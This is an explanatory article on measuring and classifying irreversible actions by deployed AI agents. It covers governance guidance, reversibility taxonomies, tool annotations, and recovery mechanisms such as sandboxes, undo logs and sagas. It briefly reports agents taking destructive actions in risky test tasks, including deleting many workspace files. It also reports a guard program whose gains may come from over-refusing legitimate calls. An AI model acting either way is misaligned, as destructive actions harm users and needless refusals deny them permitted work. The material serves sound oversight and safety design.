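# Counting the irreversible actions of deployed AI agents as a measure of how deeply they are integrated

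## What are irreversible actions by AI agents, and why count them?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, picks a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. Tools let the model read and write files, query databases, send messages, make payments or operate a web browser. A single request to a tool is a tool call. Definitions of an agent differ in detail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, gives the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user sets.

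Many actions by AI agents are easy to undo, but some are irreversible, such as paying a fraudster or deleting the only copy of a database. Counting these irreversible actions might show how deeply an agent is integrated into the work around it. If trials could estimate the count before release, developers and customers would have some warning. No standard metric of this kind exists, and whether one could work depends first on what "irreversible" means for a particular action in a particular organisation.

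### A session of four tool calls

Suppose a software company asks an agent to close the account of a customer who has cancelled. The agent reads a configuration file, edits it to remove the customer, deletes the customer's table from the database, and emails the customer to confirm.

Reading the file doesn't change it, so there is nothing to undo. But its contents are now in the model's context, and a later step can copy them elsewhere. If the file contains a password and the email quotes it, the email causes the lasting harm.

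The edit is harder to judge, because whether it can be undone depends on how the agent made it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can back up a file before its own editing tools change it. The user can then rewind to an earlier prompt, which restores the old contents and deletes files the agent has created since. Anthropic's documentation warns that rewinding does not reverse changes made by shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, unless one of the editing tools had also changed the same file. An edit made with a shell command may therefore be recoverable only if someone kept another copy, even though the user could have easily undone the same edit had an editing tool made it. Even when the old version can be restored, doing so wipes out colleagues' work if they have since built on the edited file.

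The person at the keyboard can usually do little to recover the deleted table. A database administrator can restore it from a backup if someone made one before the deletion and it has not expired under the company's retention schedule. Any rows added after the last backup are lost. If the company has no backup, the whole table may be unrecoverable.

Some mail programs wait briefly before sending an email. Once it is sent, control passes to the customer, and nobody at the company can remove it from the customer's inbox or make the customer forget it. An employee can send a correction, which may be enough if the email gave the wrong closing date but will not be enough if it disclosed another customer's records.

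An irreversible action is one whose effects the responsible people can neither undo nor adequately compensate for with the means and time they have. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action can make its effects acceptable, as a refund does after a charge. The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it. Researchers have proposed more formal classes, but even under this plain definition, irreversibility depends partly on the people and systems around the agent. For example, whether deleting a database table is irreversible depends on whether the company has good backups.

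Two measures follow. The irreversible count is the number of irreversible actions that an agent or a deployment takes in a stated period. The irreversible share divides irreversible tool calls by all tool calls in the same sample:

$$\text{irreversible share} = \frac{\text{irreversible tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

If the email in the example cannot be undone and the company has a good backup of the table, the count of irreversible actions is 1 and their share is 1/4, or 25%. Without the backup, the count is 2 and the share is 50%, although the agent's behavior is the same. If the company has the backup but the agent reads 96 more files before it starts, the count stays at 1 and the share drops to 1%. A low share can therefore mean that an agent rarely takes irreversible actions, or only that it reads many files first.

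The tool call is more a convenient unit than a natural one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses it to analyze traffic from outside customers because the company could not reliably link their separate requests into sessions. The study estimates that 0.8% of these calls appeared irreversible. This is a share of calls, so converting it to a count for a particular deployment requires knowing how many calls that deployment makes.

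### Withdrawing an agent and undoing what it did

Suppose the company switches the agent off on Friday. The agent stops sending emails and deleting tables, but the emails it sent on Thursday are still in customers' inboxes.

Withdrawing an agent stops its future actions but does not undo its past ones. Undoing those takes different tools, such as a backup or a record of earlier states, and often different people, such as someone with authority to issue refunds. People can also undo an action without withdrawing the agent, as when a programmer reverses a bad edit and lets the agent continue.

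Official guidance covers both halting an agent and restoring an earlier state, though a reader can easily confuse the two. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents in June to its technical standard for government AI. The addendum's introduction groups kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning in one recommendation, with the aims of halting operations quickly, containing harm and restoring the last known safe state. A kill switch halts operations. Restoring the safe state requires rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state and works only if someone recorded that state.

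The detailed requirement on decommissioning is narrower and covers only the agent itself. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to shut down an agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. Repairing the agent's earlier effects on other people's systems is a separate job, and an agency that discards the logs too soon makes that job harder, since the logs show what needs repair.

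"Rollback" can mean undoing an agent's actions or returning the agent to an earlier version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the second meaning. It recommends versioning and rollback so that operators can return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". Replacing a misbehaving agent with an older, better-behaved version does not restore the deleted table, so an organisation could truthfully report that it has rollback and still be unable to recover any of the lost records.

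### From lasting effects to dependence

Each irreversible action, such as sending an email, has an effect that remains after the agent is withdrawn. If an agent takes ten such actions a month for a year and the company then switches it off, 120 effects remain. The running total never falls, so a growing number might show that a deployment is becoming hard to reverse.

"Hard to reverse" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody can restore the world to its state before the agent arrived, which the running total of irreversible actions measures almost by definition. It can also mean that the organisation can no longer do without the agent. Integration depth here refers to this second condition, which is how far people, organisations and other systems have come to depend on an agent and on what it has done, so that removing it would be disruptive.

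Governments already ask about this kind of dependence without referring to irreversible actions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an impact analysis for any AI system that an Australian agency retires. The analysis should identify dependencies, risks and the alternatives needed to keep services running. IMDA advises organisations to consider how many business processes an agent supports and how critical they are, and the May 2026 version of its guidance added material on how the loss of staff skills can affect business continuity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that has access to payments, email and contracts, and whose outputs other agents gradually come to rely on. They are concerned about security, because an attacker who takes over the agent inherits the trust placed in it. The same reliance would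 also make the agent hard to remove.

The idea that lasting effects indicate dependence is a hypothesis, and either could occur without the other. An agent that sends a thousand unwanted marketing emails leaves a thousand lasting effects on which nobody depends. An agent that only summarises documents may take no irreversible actions, yet an office that has stopped reading the originals would struggle without it. The hypothesis looks most plausible where an irreversible action creates an obligation. IMDA gives contracts and sales as examples of changes that are hard to reverse because they trigger later duties. When an agent signs a supply contract, somebody has to manage the deliveries, and if only the agent has the details, the contract also increases dependence on the agent.

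Another difficulty is that any agent in steady use accumulates irreversible actions, so a rising total may reflect only how long the agent has run and how heavily it is used. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that deployments with higher counts are harder to remove than others of similar age and activity.

### Who already treats reversibility as a risk factor

The idea that reversibility matters to agent risk is much better established than the idea of counting irreversible actions. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, released by Partnership on AI in September 2025, examines how much automated monitoring an agent needs while it works. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and the report's co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft.

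Their answer depends on three factors. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for an agent that handles sensitive financial data or can alter critical code, and low for one that schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing and chaining tools freely or keeping memory between sessions. High stakes, irreversible outcomes and broad affordances each strengthen the case for monitoring that can halt the agent or call in a person.

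Separating stakes from reversibility is useful because they can vary independently. A mistaken greeting in an email is permanent but trivial, while a fault in a critical system can be grave even if an engineer restores the previous version within an hour. A count of irreversible actions captures only reversibility, so it gives the greeting the same weight as the loss of a medical archive.

The Partnership on AI framework is coarse as a counting rule. It defines reversibility as a matter of degree but sorts its examples into two groups. The irreversible actions are initiating financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. The reversible ones are working in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and acting through outside services with "conditional reversibility". Applied literally to the four-call session, this list makes three calls irreversible, because the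 file edit also overwrites data. The irreversible share is then 75%, compared with 25% for the same session when the count allows for a company's good backup and working rewind function. The examples suit their purpose of alerting designers to actions that deserve attention, but they don't account for what a particular organisation can restore.

Guidance from Singapore's IMDA makes the same main point but organises it differently. It treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Autonomy and task complexity affect likelihood, while reversibility affects impact, along with the agent's domain, its access to sensitive data and external systems, and the scope of its actions. To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also advises human approval before irreversible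 actions, and gives permanent deletion, sent communications and payments as examples. Partnership on AI's three examples are nearly the same, and IMDA refers readers to that report for more, so the overlap shows that the idea has spread but is weak evidence that the two bodies reached the same list independently.

As a security measure, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommend that organisations classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend that a person approve actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records, and that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment of risk over efficiency.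 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires oversight of government AI agents to include a way for people to intervene in "irreversible or high-risk actions".

This advice uses reversibility to decide in advance how much freedom an agent should have. Organisations that follow it will change the number of irreversible actions their agents take. Forbidding an agent to act lowers the count, but requiring approval need not, because an email that a manager approved is as permanent as any other.

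Singapore's framework describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and cut its yearly licensing costs by $121,000. According to IMDA, the company first scored every type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, on reversibility, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, are handled by the agent without an engineer. Dayos considers these fully reversible, although revoking a person's access does not take back what that person has already read. Another 30% are partly reversible, and an engineer must approve them before the agent acts. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as production deployments and security changes. By the company's own classification, its agent should take very few irreversible actions, even though it receives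 every internal IT request.

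## How can an action be classed as reversible or irreversible?

Dayos sorted its IT tickets by its own judgement, and another company might have sorted the same tickets differently. Other people can repeat a count only if it has written rules for classifying each action. Two groups of researchers published such rules in 2026, one with four classes and one with five, and they disagree even about how to classify an email.

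### Four classes defined by what undoes an action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what an agent should do when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. It divides the agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the information in the model's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. The world state, $W$, consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, only some of which software can roll back. An action's class depends on what it does to $W$.

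In the definitions below, $\text{exec}(a)$ means carrying out action $a$. The symbol $\circ$ joins two actions, with the right one happening first, and $\text{id}$ means no change.

- An idempotent action does not modify $W$, so there is nothing to undo. Its formula is $\text{exec}(a) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{exec}(a)$: doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Reading a file and fetching a web page are examples.
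- A reversible action has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$, such that $\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$. Creating a file is reversible because deleting the file undoes it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action, $\text{comp}(a)$, leaves $W$ in a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. An agent can follow an email with a correction, or cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
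- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The formula for idempotent actions covers more actions than the verbal definition does. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, so deletion satisfies the formula. Only the condition that $W$ stays unchanged excludes deletions, and a programmer who implemented the formula alone would class them with reads. The file example for reversible actions also works in only one direction. Deleting a file undoes its creation, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if someone still has the contents.

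The classes come from database research, where a "saga" is a long transaction whose steps each have a compensating step. Zhai and colleagues use them to show that some losses are unavoidable. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to pay for the compensation. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, nobody can fully satisfy the instruction. A more capable model doesn't change this once the action has happened, but a different tool might, such as a booking system with a cancellation function. An agent's count of irreversible actions could therefore fall because a supplier improved its software.

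### Five classes defined by who can restore what

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify actions by what the principal, their term for the person or program that acts, could restore after a tool call succeeds as requested. They count only what the principal could restore with the authority and recovery tools it already has. Their scheme does not cover malfunctioning tools. For each class, they suggest a limit on the agent's freedom.

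| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
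| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act autonomously |

An action must meet three conditions to be classed as R1. A version history or a copy made before the call must contain the full prior state. The principal must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition, since a record of a deleted value does not give the agent permission to restore it.

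A call with several effects takes the class of its most serious effect. For example, a call that edits a private file and also posts its contents publicly is R4, even if the file has a good backup.

The two schemes mostly match, but R3 has no counterpart among the four classes, and the schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can later delete the stored message, because the recipients may have read it. Both positions are coherent, since Zhai and colleagues consider whether the user can still end up with an acceptable result, while Waghmare and Sufi consider whether anyone can take the information back. Under the plain definition of an irreversible action, which allows for adequate compensation, whether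 a sent email is irreversible depends on what it contained.

### One deletion under different conditions

Researchers in automated planning have a definition that shows why "is deletion reversible?" has no general answer. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work in STRIPS, a formal language in which a state is a set of facts and an action adds or removes facts. Let $a[s]$ be the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $S$ be a set of states. The action is uniformly $S$-reversible if a single sequence of actions $\pi$ exists such that

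$$\pi[a[s]] = s \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ in which } a \text{ is applicable.}$$

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on the set of states $S$ used in the definition. If every state in $S$ has a current backup, restoring the backup may undo a deletion in all of them. If $S$ also includes a state without a backup, no single sequence of actions undoes the deletion in every state.

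Neither group of researchers rates the example of the agent that deletes a departing customer's table, but their definitions can be applied to it. If the database keeps old versions, the agent has permission to restore them, and nobody outside the company has seen the change, then the deletion is R1, and it is reversible in the four-class scheme. Both classifications hold only as long as the database keeps the old version. If versions expire after 30 days, an attempt to restore the table on day 31 fails, so anyone counting irreversible actions has to decide when to judge each one.

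Without versions or a backup, the deletion is R4 and irreversible, so the two schemes agree here as well.

A deletion is harder to class when only an administrator can restore the backup. The record still exists, but the agent cannot write it back, so the second condition fails and the deletion is R3. The formula of Zhai and colleagues doesn't account for who carries out the inverse, so it classes the same deletion as reversible if the backup is current. The plain definition also makes the deletion less serious than R3 suggests, because the administrator is one of the people responsible for the system. A company that adds R3 to its irreversible total is therefore partly counting how often its agents would need someone else to undo their actions.

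Copies held by others can make a deletion easier or harder to reverse. If the company has no backup but a business partner downloaded the table last week, the company may get the data back by asking for it, which makes the deletion R3. If the company can restore its own table, but the partner's system copied the table after the deletion and closed the accounts that had disappeared from it, the deletion cannot be R1 because an outsider has acted on the changed state. It is R2 if a message to the partner reopens the accounts at a known cost, and higher if it does not. If the agent deleted the table because someone had published it by mistake, restoring it would be easy but pointless, since the lasting harm came from the publication and the deletion did not recall any copies.

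The tool in all these cases could have the same name, such as "delete table". Other names are even less informative. A tool that runs SQL, the usual language for databases, can read a table or destroy it, depending on the text the agent supplies. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading, is not necessarily harmless, because it can call functions that do more than read. They also describe a browser tool called "browser_find", which sounds like a search but has an option to write its output to a file. An AI assistant that proposed labels for their study missed this option and suggested R0. In their recovery experiments, even closing a browser tab lost a draft in some browsers but not in others.

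### Registry, hints or search

Someone still has to assign the classes to thousands of calls, and researchers have tried three ways of doing it.

Waghmare and Sufi maintain a registry, a list of real tools with a class and a written reason for each. A tool's starting class reflects the broadest effect it can have. Ordered rules then apply to the arguments, the details the agent supplies with a call, and the first rule that matches can lower the class. A lowering rule must describe a narrow form known to be safe, such as a request for a preview, rather than just the absence of a dangerous word. Unrecognised calls get R4.

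A company can override an action's class if it records why. For example, it can lower a file edit to R1 by declaring which state it saves beforehand, how to restore that state and how long it keeps the copy. If the software cannot confirm the copy before the call, the edit goes back to its original class. No override can lower the class of an action that is still a disclosure. The classifier only checks that the declaration and the confirmation exist. It does not make the backup and cannot tell whether the backup is complete. All 738 automated checks of the rules gave the expected class, but the researchers derived the expectations from the same rules, so the result shows that the program follows the rules but does not test whether the rules are right.

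The second method uses labels that tools already have. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers attach yes-or-no hints to their tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post from the project, lists four. The read-only hint means that the tool does not modify its environment. The destructive hint separates changes that may destroy something from purely additive ones. The idempotent hint means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect, so a deletion can be idempotent. The open-world hint means that the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does.

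None of the four hints covers whether an action can be undone. A sent email usually can't be taken back, but under the wording in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, a developer could honestly mark an email tool as non-destructive because it only adds. A tool that overwrites a file counts as destructive even if the system keeps every old version. Each hint describes a whole tool, so it can't distinguish harmless calls to that tool from harmful ones. Developers can also get the hints wrong or lie, so the protocol requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

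Waghmare and Sufi map hints to classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other open-world tool becomes R4. Among the rest, destructive tools become R3 and non-destructive ones R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint covers compensation.

Missing hints matter more than wrong ones. Under the protocol's defaults, an application should assume that a tool can modify things, can destroy them and reaches the open world unless told otherwise. The mapping therefore classes a tool with no hints as R4, even if it only reads the time. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run tool servers at random from the protocol's official registry, could start 195 of them, and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. For tools like these, a count based on hints would largely reflect developers leaving the fields blank.

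Coverage looks better among remote servers. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on such servers and found the hints in wide use. But they judged the hints too coarse for recovery, which depends on facts such as whether an effect occurred and whether anyone can compensate for it. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March 2026, and a working group planned to discuss whether software should evaluate some hints when a tool is called, which could let a hint depend on the call's arguments.

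In the third method, used in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program intercepts a proposed tool call and searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it. The program uses a table, written by hand for each domain, that relates every tool that changes something to possible undo steps. It also uses the current state of the database, which it rebuilds at every turn. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. In the scoring rules below, $w$ is the table author's confidence in the entry and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the share lost in compensation.

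| Relation in the table | Score | Example from an airline |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes the action | $w$ | None |
| The tool can undo its own effect if a condition holds | $w$ if it holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| Another action compensates at a loss | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ | Changing flights and paying the fare difference |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
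| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

The airline has no exact inverses because booking again after a cancellation creates a new reservation number. The score of a whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

The program refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$, and the call goes ahead. If the loss is 0.20 instead, the score drops to 0.76 and the program refuses the call. Any sequence that includes an email scores 0.

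An advantage of POLAR is that it lists the undo steps it proposes, so a person can inspect them. But the program never carries out these steps, and Kang and colleagues describe them as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will work. The calls POLAR blocks are also a poor guide to which actions are irreversible. Of 1,745 blocked calls in their tests, 910 were blocked because the search found no acceptable undo sequence, which can mean that the action has no inverse or that the table's author did not enter one. Almost all the others were blocked because of an outside effect. That category includes transferring a customer to a human agent, which is often the cautious thing to do.

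Anyone who turns such a score into a yes-or-no count also has to justify the cut-off, because it affects the result. In a log of 996 decisions for which the program had candidate actions to score, 70.7% had at least one candidate above a cut-off of 0.80, and 50.6% had at least one above 0.90. For the airline alone, the share fell from 36.6% at 0.80 to 17.6% at 0.85.

The program's effects on performance also don't show that it classifies actions correctly. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, it raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, a version that accepted only exact inverses, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087 points, while the full version gained 0.080, each measured against its own baseline. The benefit may have come from refusing more often, whatever the reason for the refusals.

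### How far the labels disagree

Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry with the protocol's hints for the 481 tools where they could verify both. The classes matched for 363 tools and differed for 118, or 24.5%. The hints gave the higher class in 85 of those cases and the lower one in 33. Thirteen of the differences were inevitable because the registry classed those tools as R2, which the mapping from hints to classes cannot produce. More worryingly, ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had hints marking them as read-only.

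Of the 481 tools, 98 (20%) are in R4 according to the registry and 154 (32%) according to the hints. Only 73 tools are in R4 according to both.

A mismatch between a hint and a registry label may come from a wrong label, a wrong hint or a crude mapping, so the 24.5% is not an error rate for the hints. The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and nobody has checked all of them against what the tools do. The hints also cover different questions from the registry, and the researchers devised the mapping that turns them into classes.

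A second comparison tested the registry against the judgment of Sufi, one of the two authors, who reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The number of tools in R4 rose from 34 to 65, and R1 was left almost empty. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable (R1), Sufi kept one there, moved 15 to R2 and spread the other 15 over R3 and R4.

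The 51% match is not an accuracy rate either. Sufi, a co-author, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, and some of those proposals were wrong, as with "browser_find". The sample also over-represents the hardest cases, because it included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, where both classes are rare. Weighting the results by how common each class is in the registry would raise the match to about 74%. The irreversible share of tools would still rise, from about 21% in the draft to about 31%.

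Much of the gap seems to come from questions that the rules leave open, such as whether a notification sent as a side effect counts as disclosure. Under the registry's convention it does not, so a reviewer who counts every possible notification will rate many tools higher. Reviewers can also differ on who must be able to carry out the recovery and whether to account for the chance that it fails.

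Raters agree more often when the question is simpler. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models from different companies use a written guide to label tools as destructive or not. The models agreed on 89% of tools, with a kappa of 0.70 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Two people then labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, and their joint verdict matched the final AI label for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five mismatches, the AI label was "destructive" and the people judged the action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. However, a tool counts as destructive if any possible call to it could do lasting damage, so the label can't be used to identify which of an agent's calls did.

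All these figures describe tools, but a count of irreversible actions measures calls to those tools. The more often an agent calls a tool, the more a disagreement over how to class it can affect the count. Suppose one agent sends 1,000 routine emails to customers in a month and another deletes 50 files that have no backup. Under the four classes of Zhai and colleagues, the first agent has taken no irreversible actions and the second has taken 50. Under the classes of Waghmare and Sufi, the totals are 1,000 and 50. The choice of scheme therefore changes which agent has the higher count, and averaging over more months would not fix this.

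A count can still be useful to a company that applies one scheme consistently to one deployment. To compare deployments, the people counting would need to publish their rules with the total and show R3 separately. They would also need to keep each call's arguments and a note of which backups existed at the time, so that someone who classes emails differently could reclassify the calls.

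## What can sandboxes, undo logs and rollback restore?

A count of irreversible actions depends on how well the recovery tools around the agent work. Database engineers developed most of these tools decades ago. They work well on data that one organisation controls, but much less well once other people have seen or changed it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems an agent can affect, so there is less to restore, but it restores nothing itself. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in one by default. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the cloud version works in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. On a user's machine, the operating system lets the agent's commands write only to the workspace, which is the folder where the user started Codex, and blocks their network connections. Codex can still read files almost anywhere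 on the machine, according to OpenAI's account of its Windows sandbox.

Under these defaults, a command cannot email a customer or delete a table on a remote server, but it can still delete everything in the workspace. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean the folder", which sounds harmless but can lead to a command that destroys files.

A sandbox prevents an agent from doing some useful work. OpenAI launched the cloud version with no network access, and users asked for more control. An agent may, for example, need to download software the user forgot to install. Users can now choose which websites the agent may reach in each project.

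Users can also remove the limits by approving a command to run outside the sandbox when it fails inside, or by choosing a mode OpenAI calls "danger-full-access", which lifts the file and network restrictions. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows only the modes that keep the sandbox on. Tools from connected apps have a separate check. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it uses a tool with the destructive hint, but this covers only tools whose developers set the hint.

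### Snapshots

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Software rolls back by replacing the current state with that copy.

For an agent, the copy has to include more than files. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, save a checkpoint before every action:

$$C_i = (s_i, h_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the environment at step $i$ and $h_i$ is the agent's context, the record of what it has done and seen. If software restored only the environment, the context would still contain claims that are no longer true, such as "the file now has the new address". The system restores both and keeps a separate memory of lessons from the failed attempt.

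A person or program must also decide how far back to go. Rolling back too far throws away finished work, and not rolling back far enough leaves the cause of the failure in place. Yu and colleagues have an AI model look for the latest checkpoint that no longer contains the obstacle. Their method raised average success on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they tested. But these were benchmark tasks, where software can reset the whole environment, which it can't do when that environment includes a company's customers.

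Copying files takes time and space, so engineers leave some out. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system for agents that copies the working folder before each command runs. A larger folder takes longer to copy, which delays the command. To save time, the system skips some folders, including the one where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, so it can't restore them.

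Many programmers use Git for snapshots, but it also misses things. Chen and colleagues ran 15 trials in which software tried to undo an agent's step that had gone wrong. After Git's restore command, a median of 73 differences from the original folder remained, largely because Git had not been tracking the new files. A more thorough pair of Git commands removed the leftovers in most cases, but work could resume correctly in only 12 of the 15 trials because Git had not restored some file permissions. Chen and colleagues' own system passed all 15 trials.

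### An undo log, step by step

An undo log saves only what changes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes the standard form, in which each record lists the changed item with its old and new values.

Suppose a company asks an agent to reassign 40 crates of stock from warehouse A to warehouse B for an order. A holds 100 crates and B holds 15. The agent updates both figures, notices that the order is for 50 crates, and moves ten more. It then tries to mark the order as ready but fails because the customer has cancelled, and by then the log contains four records.

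| Record | Item | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouse A | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | Warehouse B | 15 | 55 |
| 3 | Warehouse A | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | Warehouse B | 55 | 65 |

The software undoes the task by reading the log from the bottom and writing back each old value. It sets B to 55 and A to 60, then B to 15 and A to 100, which are their starting values. Reading from the top would have left A at 60 and B at 55, because the later entries would have overwritten the starting values.

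The software has to save each undo record before it makes the change, or a crash between the two steps would leave an unrecorded change. A crash can also interrupt an undo, so Gray requires that undoing an action a second time do no further harm.

The log also has to survive whatever went wrong. Gray's advice to keep copies on several devices that fail independently was about broken disks, but it also applies to agents. If an agent's login can delete the database, the log and the backups, one mistaken command can destroy all three, however many disks they are on. The copies therefore need to be stored where the agent's login can't delete them.

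### Transactions and actions that can't be rolled back

A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. If everything succeeds, the transaction commits and its changes become permanent. If anything fails, it aborts, and the database uses the undo log to remove every change. In the warehouse example, the failed fifth step would abort the transaction and return the stock to 100 and 15.

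Until the commit, the database hides the changes from everyone else, usually by locking the affected records. Otherwise a purchasing program might read that A is down to 50 crates and order more. Undoing the agent's task would then mean undoing the purchase too, and the purchase may already be final.

Gray sorts actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undo. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can be undone and must be if the transaction aborts. Real actions can't be undone. Gray's example is a cash machine paying out money, and an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's adds drilling a hole in a piece of metal. The system records a planned real action and performs it only once the transaction commits. Commitment is also a real action, so anyone who finds a mistake afterwards has to run a compensating transaction.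 For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment.

*Cordon* applies this design to agents. File changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent can see, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the software checks everything together, then either commits the files and releases the messages or discards both. This can catch problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may leak the key.

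Chen and colleagues tested agents on 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and *Cordon* stopped all 45. In one task, a clean-up command deleted many files inside the permitted workspace, which an ordinary sandbox would allow. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that *Cordon*'s rules address, which makes its perfect score less impressive. When *Cordon* asked a person for approval and always received it, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

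An outbox delays the moment when an email becomes irreversible. A company that uses one should count emails when the software releases them, since an agent that writes ten emails and has eight cancelled in the outbox has sent only two. After release, the system can record what it sent and help compensate for it, but it can't take anything back. It also can't protect against tools whose effects it can't observe, so it either blocks those tools or records that they crossed the boundary.

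Agents often can't use transactions even when the database supports them. Waghmare and Sufi tested a common tool that lets agents update SQLite, a small database program. The tool commits each update before it reports back to the agent, so when the researchers issued the rollback command, no transaction was open to roll back.

Long tasks are a harder problem. According to Gray, transactions at the largest banks and airlines in 1981 lasted a second or two. A travel booking could last days, during which nobody else could use the locked records. Deadlocks, where two transactions each wait for the other to release a record, also become much more common. Gray estimates that their frequency rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size makes them 16 times as frequent. An agent that works on a shared database for an hour would have the same problems.

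### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, with their compensating steps, for such long transactions. Each step commits immediately, so nothing stays locked. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted the method for groups of AI agents. If $T_i$ is a step and $C_i$ its compensating step, a failure at step $j$ produces the sequence

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

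In one example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Germany: a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight.

Cancelling an agent's flight and Berlin hotel bookings is compensation rather than a rollback, because the airline may keep a fee and the hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room.

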